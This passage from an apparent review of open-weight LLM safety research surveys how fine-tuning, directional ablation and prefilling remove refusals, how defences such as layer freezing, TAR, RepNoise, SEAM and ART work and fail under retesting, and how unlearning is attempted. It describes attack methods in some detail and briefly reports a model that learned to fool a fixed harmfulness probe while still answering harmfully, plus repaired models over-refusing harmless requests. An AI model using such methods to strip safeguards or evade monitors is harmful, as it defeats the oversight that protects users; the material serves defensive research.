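One explanation, which Qi and colleagues argued for in a later paper, is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Suppose a model opens 99% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" and then always refuses, and opens the other 1% with "Sure" and then always complies. Fine-tuning that raises the chance of "Sure" to 90% would cut refusal from 99% to 10% without changing how the model continues from either opening.

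The opening of a response strongly affects whether a damaged model refuses, but doesn't fully determine it. Guo and colleagues forced the two Llama models with extra refusal training to open with an apology. Unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on 10,000 extra refusals, but only from 85.7% to 34.8% in the one trained on 256. In the remaining unsafe answers, the models apologised and then complied.

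Another explanation is that safety training makes only a small change to how a model uses the abilities it gained in pretraining. On this view, a pretrained model can already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and answer both, and safety training only links recognition of a harmful request to a refusal. Fine-tuning breaks that link but leaves those abilities intact, which would explain why the damaged model stays capable and why repair can be quick.

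Guo and colleagues looked for the surviving recognition by converting the residual stream at each layer into scores for possible next words. In the damaged model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. They also copied the healthy model's final-layer activations into the damaged model, which restored 96.9% of the original gap between refusal and compliance. The high figure is unsurprising, because the final layer's output almost completely determines the next word.

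A further explanation is that refusal depends on a small share of the weights, so that a small change in the wrong place is enough to break it. Wei and colleagues argued for this in 2024 from experiments with pruning, which deletes selected weights, and with low-rank changes. Guo and colleagues approached the same idea through the Fisher matrix, which describes how sensitive a model's answers are to small changes in its weights:

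$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, g_i^{\top}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for example *i*, which lists how much the log-probability of the right answer would change if each weight moved slightly. For a harmful request, the right answer is a refusal. Each eigenvalue of *F* measures how sensitive these log-probabilities are to moving the weights in one direction. If the eigenvalues are 6, 3 and 1, the first direction accounts for 60% of the total sensitivity.

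Guo and colleagues measured a model before adding any safety training of their own, and found that the 64 largest eigenvalues in each part accounted for 49% of the sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples increased the largest eigenvalue in the last layer 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. This fits the pattern of refusals collapsing while knowledge mostly survives, but it shows only that the eigenvalues and refusals change together.

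These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different defences. If safety training mainly affects the opening words of a response, developers should train models to return to refusing after they have begun to comply. If it suppresses harmful abilities but leaves them intact, only removing those abilities will help for long. If refusal depends on a few weights, a company that fine-tunes models for its customers could simply protect those weights.

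### Freezing the layers that seem to matter

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the last of those ideas in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They used LoRA to fine-tune each of six models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples, three times per amount. An answer counted as a refusal if it matched a list of stock phrases and read as coherent text. Fine-tuning on 100 examples cut every model's refusal rate from at least 91% to at most 6%.

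Lee and colleagues first tested whether the damaged models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They used linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations and classify a request as harmful if the sum exceeds a threshold. They fitted the probes on the undamaged models and applied them unchanged to the damaged ones. Across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, the probes' AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.995. A simple classifier based only on which words each request contained scored about 0.84, and the probes beat it in 67 of the 72 cases.

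The threshold was much less reliable after the damage. Suppose half the requests are harmful and score 0.8, the other half are harmless and score 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. If damage lowers every score by 0.4, the harmful requests still rank above the harmless ones, so the AUROC remains 1, but the probe classifies every request as harmless and is right only half the time. Something similar happened in the real models, where the old threshold classified at most 60% of requests correctly in 49 of the 72 cases.

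Most of the ability to separate the requests comes from pretraining, so the high AUROC does not show that safety training survived. Lee and colleagues ran the same test on three pretrained models with no safety training and got AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions. The small difference is good evidence for the thin-layer explanation.

Next, they looked for the depth at which refusal breaks. They ran the healthy and damaged models on the same text and, at every token, replaced the damaged model's residual stream after one layer with the healthy model's. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, doing this at layer 12 restored almost no refusals. Doing it at layer 15 raised the refusal rate to 77–91%, close to the original 92–96%. The layers above 15 were still damaged but could produce refusals when given healthy input. Substituting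 healthy activations from a harmless request had almost no effect, so the repair depended on what the activations represented.

The other five models showed a similar jump, each at its own depth. This suggests that the damage that matters lies at or below the jump, and that a defender should freeze those layers so that fine-tuning cannot change them. Li and colleagues had already proposed freezing a band of "safety layers" and reported good results with ordinary and backdoored training data.

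Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to the measured depth and repeated the fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Refusal was between 0% and 3% on all six models, about the same as with no layers frozen. Freezing the layer bands that Li and colleagues had published for four models left refusal on those models at 0% to 19%. The table shows where copying in healthy activations restored refusal before and after the freeze.

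| Model | Number of layers | Layers frozen | Recovery depth, nothing frozen | Recovery depth after freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0–17 | 15 | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 32 | 0–15 | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 0–16 | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0–20 | 19 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0–31 | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 0–39 | 36–40 | 43 |

Freezing layers guarantees some of the upward shift. The frozen layers are identical in the two models, so copying their activations from one to the other changes nothing, and any recovery has to come from higher layers. But freezing doesn't guarantee that the fine-tuning would still succeed, or that on Llama the new recovery depth would be ten layers above the frozen ones. Llama is also the only model on which the researchers moved the freeze boundary step by step. When they froze only layers 0 to 5, the recovery depth stayed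 at 15, so the damage seems to move only when the freeze covers the layers where it would otherwise occur.

On four of the six models, leaving a single layer free to change at the top was still enough to bring refusal down to 13% or less. The two OLMo models held out better, refusing 66% to 96% of the time in that setting. Nobody has explained why. (The newer Olmo-3.1-32B was also the model that most resisted direction-based ablation in Young's comparison, which may be a coincidence.)

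The freeze looks more effective when a classifier judges how harmful the answers are. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, rated 23% to 63% of OLMo-2-13B's answers unsafe with the measured layers frozen, compared with 89% to 95% without the freeze. On Llama-3.1-8B, the improvement was only a few percentage points. Across the six models, 30% of answers after the freeze were neither refusals nor unsafe, up from 7%. Many of these answers restated the request and added that it was illegal or unethical. They don't help anyone commit a crime, but they also don't contain the phrases used to identify refusals.

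Freezing layers does help when a little harmful data gets into the training set by accident. When 5 of 100 training examples were harmful and the rest taught an ordinary task, Llama with its lower 18 layers frozen still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned the task. Without the freeze, it refused at most 10%. With 15 harmful examples in 100, the frozen model refused only 8% to 14%. Lee and colleagues ran this mixed test only on Llama. When the training data was purely harmful but contained only a few examples, freezing also kept refusal near its original level on OLMo-2-7B and partly preserved it on Tulu and Qwen. A company could reasonably use the freeze to protect customers whose data is slightly contaminated, but not to stop a customer who chooses how much harmful data to include.

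### Subtracting the damage

A defender who has the original weights can also try to repair a model afterwards. The change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix is the difference between the two versions, and singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{damaged}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece takes the input's component along one direction, $v_i$, scales it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, which is the piece's strength, and adds the result to the output along another direction, $u_i$. If the strengths are 4, 2 and 1, their squares are 16, 4 and 1, so the two largest pieces account for 20/21, or about 95%, of the squared total. Subtracting those two from the damaged matrix leaves a change of strength 1.

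Lee and colleagues removed the two largest pieces from every matrix that the fine-tuning had changed. This restored refusal in all four models they tried, as long as the fine-tuning had been short and had changed only the attention matrices (the part of each layer that moves information between words). Refusal returned to between 76% and 100%, whereas removing two random directions never brought it above 26%. Averaged over 12 runs on three of the models, refusal on one prompt set was 95.5% originally, 1.0% after the fine-tuning and 94.0% after the repair. The repaired models wrongly refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests.

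This suggests that a few harmful examples all push the weights in much the same way, towards answering where the model used to refuse. The comparison with random directions doesn't fully establish this, because the two largest pieces also make up much more of the change than two random ones do. On Llama, after a short fine-tune on 100 harmful examples, the two largest pieces made up about 69% of the squared total.

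The repair worked less well after more extensive fine-tuning. On Llama, it restored 99% of the original refusal rate in the basic setting, 74% when fine-tuning also changed the other matrices in each layer, and 35% when that training ran for longer. Neither change was designed to get around the repair, and an attacker who knows about the repair can defeat it.

A defender would want this repair mainly for a model that had also learned something useful, because otherwise it is simpler to go back to the original. On nine Llama models fine-tuned on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data, the repair kept almost all of one kind of improvement and lost most of another. The models still gave high probability to good reference answers, keeping 98% of that gain on average. But when they wrote answers of their own, they kept only 28% of the gain in word overlap with the references. (For each model,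 this was the smallest removal that restored refusal, which meant between one and four pieces.)

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes reversing directional ablation by writing the original model's refusal direction back into the fine-tuned model's weights. Lee and colleagues tried a related activation edit and found it unreliable. On Llama, the best version restored the refusal rate to only 37%, compared with 92% originally. On Qwen, one version restored refusal of harmful requests to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, a problem that testing on harmful requests alone would have missed.

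### Teaching the model to refuse again

Restoring refusal often takes as little training as removing it. Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 100 harmful examples each, then trained them briefly on a single example in which the user asks how to get past security checks and the model politely declines. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.5% to 95.5% after the damage and fell to 0% after the repair. Mistral-7B's rate went from 23.6% to 98.5% to 16.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.1% to 98.8% to 10.0%. All three models ended slightly safer than they had started, and the repair still worked after damage from 1,000 harmful examples.

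The choice of safety example affects how well refusal is restored. An older Llama model gave unsafe answers 95.2% of the time, and any one of three general refusals brought that rate down to 0.3% or less. A refusal about malware left it at 16.4%, and one about financial advice left it at 15.2%. Adding more safety examples improved safety little further and began to hurt performance on the task the model had been fine-tuned for.

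One example can be enough because different refusals seem to require nearly the same change to the weights. Zhang, He and colleagues compared the gradient from one general refusal, which is the change to the weights that would make that refusal more likely, with the average gradient over a large set of refusals. The main directions of the two gradients overlapped by 0.83 to 0.88, where 1 is complete overlap. They also decomposed the gradient from a single example in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the 20 largest singular values accounted for 92% of the sum of the squared singular values. This is weaker evidence, because the gradient from a single example can't have a higher rank than the number of tokens in it, and this example is only a couple of sentences long.

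The group also proved that, under certain assumptions about the training loss, the number of training steps needed depends on how many directions the loss is sensitive to, not on the model's size. In their experiments, repairing models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters took at most ten passes over the example.

Guo and colleagues got similar results after harmless fine-tuning. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% when the damage came from 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough when it came from 5,000. Such quick recovery strongly suggests that the model still had most of what it needed to refuse.

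But a model can also learn to refuse too much. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that ten safety examples improved three reasoning models nearly as much as 1,000 did, and sometimes more. All ten paired a harmful request with the same style of reply, and the models then replied that way to harmless requests too. The one-example repair may have the same side effect. Zhang, He and colleagues checked for lost ability with tests of knowledge, conversation and database queries. Those tests would probably miss the problem because they contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous.

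Other attempts at repair have been less successful. Zhang, Li and colleagues tried six training methods with hundreds of examples from public safety datasets, and found that repair was often only partial. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, was the most effective method overall, but it also reduced Llama-3.1-8B's general ability the most. Gemma 2 had resisted most of the attacks, but retraining it for safety sometimes increased its unsafe answers. The one-example repair may have worked better partly because a stock refusal is much simpler to learn than the varied answers in a preference dataset.

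Few of these studies tested whether the restored refusals last. Zhang, Li and colleagues alternated damage and repair on the same models, and report that each round left the model less capable and made the next change harder for both attacker and defender. Guo and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They trained a model that had never been damaged on 256 extra refusals, and the new refusals still collapsed after 100 harmless examples. Refusals retrained with one or ten examples would probably not hold up better.

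### Retraining a model after ablation

All of those repairs were on models that had lost their refusals through fine-tuning. Evidence on ablated models is limited and comes mainly from two studies covering five original models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Retraining these models to refuse might be harder because their edited matrices can no longer write along the refusal direction.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, ablated all five models and then fine-tuned them on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset in which roughly 0.1% of the answers are refusals. Ablation reduced average refusal on 100 harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. After the fine-tuning, which was not intended to make the models safe, average refusal rose to 61%.

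The amount of refusal regained varied a lot. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 96% to 1% after ablation and rose to 51% after fine-tuning. By the durability formula given earlier, (96 − 51)/(96 − 1) = 47% of the ablation's effect remained. For Qwen3-14B, which returned to 86%, only 15% remained. Some of the effect probably remained in SOLAR-10.7B too, even though it ended at 62%, slightly above its original 60%, because the same fine-tuning raised refusal to 79% in a SOLAR model that had not been ablated.

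This fine-tuning restored the refusals without undoing the edit. Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited matrices could write along the refusal direction, and found that only about 1% of the lost strength had returned. The models must have learned to refuse in some other way. If so, ablating the same direction again might not remove the new refusals, but the group didn't test this.

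A second kind of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), restored almost no refusals. In RLHF, the model writes its own answers and a separate reward model scores them. After about 420 steps, average refusal was 7%, compared with 6% before. One likely reason is that an ablated model hardly ever refuses, so RLHF seldom has a refusal to reward, whereas OpenOrca contains refusals to copy. But the two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. Glass and colleagues also didn't vary the share of refusals in the data, so it is unknown how many an ablated model needs.

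*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tried to make an ablated Llama 3 8B safe without showing it any refusals. A probe scored how harmful the model's activations looked while it wrote an answer, and training pushed that score down. With a fixed probe, the model learned to get harmless scores while still giving harmful answers. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, the answers became much less harmful.

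The retrained model still rarely refused. Instead, it tended to reinterpret harmful requests as innocent ones. For example, when asked for a bomb-making tutorial, it gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. A count of refusals would miss most of this improvement. Because the new behaviour didn't rely on refusing, it also withstood another round of ablation.

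## Can safeguards be built to survive fine-tuning?

A developer can protect a model's weights only before releasing them. An attacker can then choose the data, the training method and how long to train. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to prepare models so that harmful fine-tuning either fails or ruins the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the aim as making the effort needed to remove a safeguard closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning.

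Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sorted fifteen of these defences into two strategies. Anchoring defences are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction defences let the model learn it, but are meant to make its general ability collapse as it does. Either strategy would be enough if it worked, because an attacker needs a model that is both harmful and competent.

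### Four ways to prepare for an attack

All fifteen defences start from an ordinary alignment loss, $L_{\text{align}}$, a number that training is designed to reduce. It is low when the model refuses harmful requests and does well on harmless ones. Each defence adds a term representing the future attacker, and Zloczower and colleagues found four templates for that term. In the formulas below, $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L_h$ is low when the model readily produces harmful answers, $L_c$ is low when it does well on harmless tasks, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much each part counts.

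One template makes the model robust to bounded changes:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of changes the developer prepares for, and training has to keep the loss low under the worst of them. The changes are to the weights in a defence called VAA and to the activations in one called Vaccine.

Another template tries to remove the harmful information itself:

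$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$$

The minus sign rewards the model for doing badly at producing harmful answers, and $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalises any useful structure in its activations on harmful text. RepNoise, the best-known example, pushes those activations towards random noise, so that later training has less useful structure to build on.

A developer can also simulate the attack during training:

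$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

$R$ penalises the attacked weights $\theta'$ for whatever the developer wants to prevent. The defence is an anchor if $R$ penalises compliance with harmful requests, while penalising competence makes the model self-destruct. CTRAP, for example, trains the attacked copy to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.

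The last template adds a term that makes harmful fine-tuning also reduce the model's capability, without simulating an attack. SEAM trains the gradients of the harmful and harmless losses to point in opposite directions. If the harmful gradient is (1, 0) and the harmless gradient is (−0.8, 0.6), an attacker's step of 0.1 against the harmful gradient lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 but raises the harmless loss by about 0.08. SDD aims for a similar effect through data, training the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text in the hope that undoing this behavior will also damage its ability to follow instructions.

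The name "self-destructing models" comes from a 2023 paper by Henderson and colleagues, who made an older type of small language model hard to train on a harmful task. Confusingly, Zloczower and colleagues classify that method as an anchor, because it works by keeping the harmful loss high.

All four templates depend on a limited view of what the attacker will do, and nothing enforces the protection once the weights are public. In SEAM, for instance, the gradients oppose each other at the released weights, but their directions can change as the attacker trains the model.

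### TAR, step by step

The best-known defence based on simulated attacks is TAR (tampering attack resistance). Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. For hazardous biology, they first made the model perform badly on the subject by pushing its activations on text about it towards random vectors. This initial safeguard did not have to be durable.

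They then ran 750 rounds of a second kind of training. In each round, they fine-tuned a copy of the model for 64 steps to recover the hazardous knowledge, calculated the weight changes that would undo this recovery in the copy, and applied the same changes to the original model. Using the copy's gradient is a shortcut, since an exact calculation would require tracing the effect of each original weight through all 64 steps. A separate loss term kept the original's activations on ordinary text close to what they had been.

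A model with one weight shows what this achieves. Suppose the model is safest when the weight is 1, its loss is the squared distance from 1, and the simulated attack always subtracts 0.6. If the weight starts at 1, the attacked copy is at 0.4, where the gradient is −1.2. The developer applies that gradient to the original weight with a learning rate of 0.1, raising it to 1.12. After enough rounds the weight settles at 1.6, so the attack lowers it to 1. But an attack twice as long subtracts 1.2 and lowers it to 0.4, the same value the shorter attack reached in the undefended model.

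The choice of loss for the attacked copy mattered a lot. Henderson and colleagues had maximised the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error became huge in the first few steps of the simulated attack but stayed low in later steps. They had more success maximising entropy, which pushes the attacked copy to spread its probability evenly over the possible next words. They eventually achieved high entropy throughout the simulated attack.

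WMDP is a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to weapons, on which guessing earns 25%. The undefended model scored 70.5% on the biology questions. Across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the model protected by TAR averaged 35.2%, while models protected by four other methods averaged between 61.3% and 66.0%.

An attacker would look for the most effective of the 26 attacks, though. Eighteen of them left the TAR model at 30% or below, but six brought it above 50%, and the best reached 68%. Tamirisa and colleagues noted that TAR was less reliable against LoRA and similar methods. The defence also lowered the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. The gain was smaller when they used TAR to protect refusals instead of knowledge. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% with ordinary refusal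 training.

Simulating attacks also takes a lot of compute. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces the simulated fine-tuning with a small network that learns to generate harmful LoRA updates while the main model learns to withstand them. The paper reports up to 27.4% more robustness than earlier defences, with less than a 0.5% loss on capability tests. Its 52 attacks include jailbreak prompts as well as changes to the weights, so the 27.4% doesn't measure durability under fine-tuning alone.

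### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the published tests of RepNoise and TAR on the developers' released defended models. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But their code never shuffled the examples, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs was about as harmful as an attack on the undefended model.

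The same thing happened with TAR, whose developers had reported that two attacks failed and a third only partly worked. Each of the three attacks raised the biology score above 60% in its best of five runs. An attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best result, so the best run matters more here than the average.

Other small changes also broke the defences. Attacks succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues ran them with a widely used public training program instead of the developers' own code. In the attacks on TAR that tended to fail, enormous gradients made the model's loss shoot up in the first few steps. Starting the training more gently avoided this, and the attack then worked every time. Much of TAR's resistance seems to have come from making the start of training unstable, which is a much weaker protection than its scores suggested.

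Some of the apparent safety came from how the developers asked the questions. The first TAR model they released scored no better than chance in the standard test format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A second version fixed this but was overcautious about harmless biology.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also largely undid both defences. Training on 100 harmless examples restored most of the harmful answers that RepNoise had suppressed, and training a TAR model on the biology text it was meant to retain restored most of the knowledge that TAR was meant to remove. Neither dataset could have taught the missing material, so the models must still have contained it. The next section discusses this problem for unlearning in general.

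### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues kept the attack unchanged but ran it for longer. They applied each of six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. These cover every template except the removal of harmful information. They then used LoRA to fine-tune each model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps. They repeated this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. They measured harmfulness at 21 points in each run with the StrongREJECT judge, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it is for the harmful request.

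In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 and a range of 0.022 to 0.520. An increase of 0.022 hardly shows that a defence failed, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. In most runs across the four models, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so many of the defences did little to delay the rise.

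The clear exception was VAA on the model Zephyr-7B, where harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But VAA had already damaged this model. Its average score on four capability tests was 0.425 at release, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and fell to 0.378 at the highest learning rate. The results therefore don't show whether the model resisted harmful training or had generally lost the ability to learn or answer anything.

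The model also lost some capability in a few other attacks. VAA on Qwen3-8B came closest to self-destruction, although it is an anchoring defence. At the highest learning rate, capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, and harmfulness peaked at 0.363 before dropping to 0.241. CTRAP, which is designed to make a model collapse, was less effective on Zephyr, where harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. Vaccine on Llama-2 had an even better result for the attacker, with capability rising from 0.451 to 0.537 as the model became more harmful.

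Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once, on one dataset, so small differences between defences mean little. They also fine-tuned for only three passes through the data, and VAA on Zephyr might fail under a longer attack.

A developer can respond by simulating longer attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which makes this affordable. PATCHER runs a long attack on a copy, records the total change in the weights, and reuses that change for many steps of defensive training before running a new attack. A theoretical result in the paper supports simulating more steps. It bounds the relative error $\sigma$ between the gradient the developer uses and the one that would really make the attacked model safer:

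$$\sigma \lesssim \eta\, a\, n + \eta\, b\,(n - m)$$

Here $m$ is the number of steps in the simulated attack, $n \ge m$ is the number in the real one, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which has to be small enough to ignore terms in $\eta^2$. The constant $a$ limits how quickly the harmful gradient can change. The constant $b$ combines a similar limit for the safe gradient with a limit on how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safe one. A longer simulation shrinks the second term. The first term grows with the length of the real attack whatever the developer does, and the attacker chooses that length. The bound therefore gives less assurance against longer attacks, although an upper bound doesn't prove that they succeed.

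PATCHER helped in experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but how much depended on the attacker's data. After full fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, the model defended with PATCHER complied with 18.2% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on another dataset, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%. The model defended with TAR complied more often than the ordinary model in both cases, at 91.2% and 97.0%.

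### Letting the attacker search

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Eight attacks were forms of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth changed internal vectors while the model ran. Because real attackers can try many settings, the researchers tried 40 for each pair of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, some attacks counted as successful produced models that could barely answer questions.

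Every model scored above 0.74 on the StrongREJECT scale after at least one attack. Some models needed a smaller increase than others to reach that level, since Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any attack. Larger size didn't protect Llama-3 in a smaller test, where one kind of harmful LoRA training brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

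Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Of these, TAR lowered the worst-case score the most, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format account for 0.08 of that gap, and wrong answers account for the rest.

Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences into three models. Four made almost no difference on the two chat models, where average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level. Some defences worked against a deliberately weakened attack with 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps. When tuned for that attack, Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in Llama-3-8B. Against full-strength LoRA training, no tuned defence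 kept harmfulness below 0.82.

### Attacks that need no training

An attacker may not have to fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested the defenses SEAM and TAR against directional ablation and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and the model continues it. Neither attack requires computing gradients or training.

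Prefilling alone had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B, but ablation was much more effective. On BeaverTails requests, ablation raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 73% with the SEAM defence, from 5% to 26% with TAR, and from 13% to 85% with no added defence.

These figures favor the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. With a single version chosen in advance, the share of requests answered was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. The size of TAR's advantage is unclear, because the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what should be the same full search on another prompt set, HarmBench. The TAR model was also weaker in general, scoring 47.4% on a knowledge test where the undefended model scored 68.0%.

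Their remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), uses ablation as the simulated attack. At each training step, ART removes the refusal direction from a copy of the model at the layer where doing so makes the copy best at giving harmful answers. It then adjusts the original weights to make the ablated copy worse at giving those answers. Developers can add ART to other defences. The table gives the share of BeaverTails requests on which each attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B.

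| Defence | Fine-tuning | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, it gave the best result against fine-tuning and nearly the best against ablation, but the protection was still weak, since an attacker could get 67% of harmful requests answered. TAR's 83.0% is far above the 26% in the earlier experiment on the same model and prompt set, probably because the group trained the defence differently. On a smaller Gemma model, ART raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

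The refusal training that Proud and Fram tested, described earlier, had the same weakness as ART. It preserved 0.888 to 0.999 of refusals under ablation but did not withstand fine-tuning. By the eighth step of fine-tuning, all six models, with or without the training, each refused at most 20% of the questions and gave garbled answers to at most 20%. The training may have delayed this by a few steps, but no more. The ablation used in training was also closely related to the one used in the attack, so the high figures for ablation apply only to an attack that the developer expected.

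Kuo and colleagues conclude that a defence which suppresses harmful answers but leaves the knowledge in place will always be open to some attack that needs fewer resources. Their experiments can't prove that this holds for every such defence, but the record so far is consistent with it.

### Is it enough to make removal expensive?

Someone with enough computing power can train a harmful model from scratch, so no change to the weights can make a capability permanently unavailable. Proud and Fram, like Tamirisa and colleagues, therefore aim to increase the resources an attacker needs. Qi and colleagues compare this to safe ratings. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, which buyers find useful even though the expert would eventually open it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users lack the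 skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated attackers remain a concern.

The aim of making removal comparable to full retraining is sound, but the defences tested so far are nowhere near it. The longest attack by Zloczower and colleagues showed the model 27,000 examples, counting repeats. Even if each was 500 tokens long, that is 13.5 million tokens, and pretraining on 15 trillion tokens uses about a million times as many. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defences in outside tests last several hundred. Searching over 40 settings multiplies the attacker's compute by 40, but the total is still small, and ablation avoids most of it.

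Safeguards also differ from safes because one person who removes them from a model can upload the stripped copy for everyone, while a burglar who opens one safe has not opened every other safe of the same make. Suppose a defence raised the cost of removing the safeguards from $200 to $20,000. If 10,000 people then downloaded the stripped copy, the cost would be $2 per user. Most users' lack of skill offers little protection once a stripped copy is online, so a defence has to be too expensive for the most determined attacker to remove, not just the typical one.

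A safeguard that only makes removal harder is more useful when people can't pass around a copy with the safeguard stripped out, or when nobody is trying to make one. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) add a layer that blocks the training signal from harmful examples, and claim only that it makes an attack take more work. They assume that the attacker can't delete or replace the layer, and has about 100 harmful examples and a single GPU. In an ordinary open-weight release, the attacker could remove the layer. Like freezing layers, Booster may protect customers who mean no harm but fine-tune on slightly contaminated data.

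A developer has to weigh this protection against the harm to the model's general performance. TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 points in its developers' biology experiment, and by more in the tests by Hossain and Kuo and their colleagues. Every honest user is permanently left with a weaker model, while an attacker has to do the extra training only once.

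## Does a capability removed after training stay removed?

The defences in the last section are mostly meant to keep an attacker from using knowledge that is still in the model. Unlearning is meant to delete that knowledge, so that an attacker would have to fine-tune the model on the subject from scratch. Evidence since 2024 suggests that the usual methods mostly hide knowledge rather than delete it, although one approach that needs more compute has done better on small models.

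### Pushing activations towards noise

The best-known method is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, the paper that also introduced the WMDP test. RMU needs a forget set, such as papers on dangerous biology, and a retain set of ordinary text. The developer picks a random direction *u* of length 1, keeps it fixed, and trains a few layers to minimise

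$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

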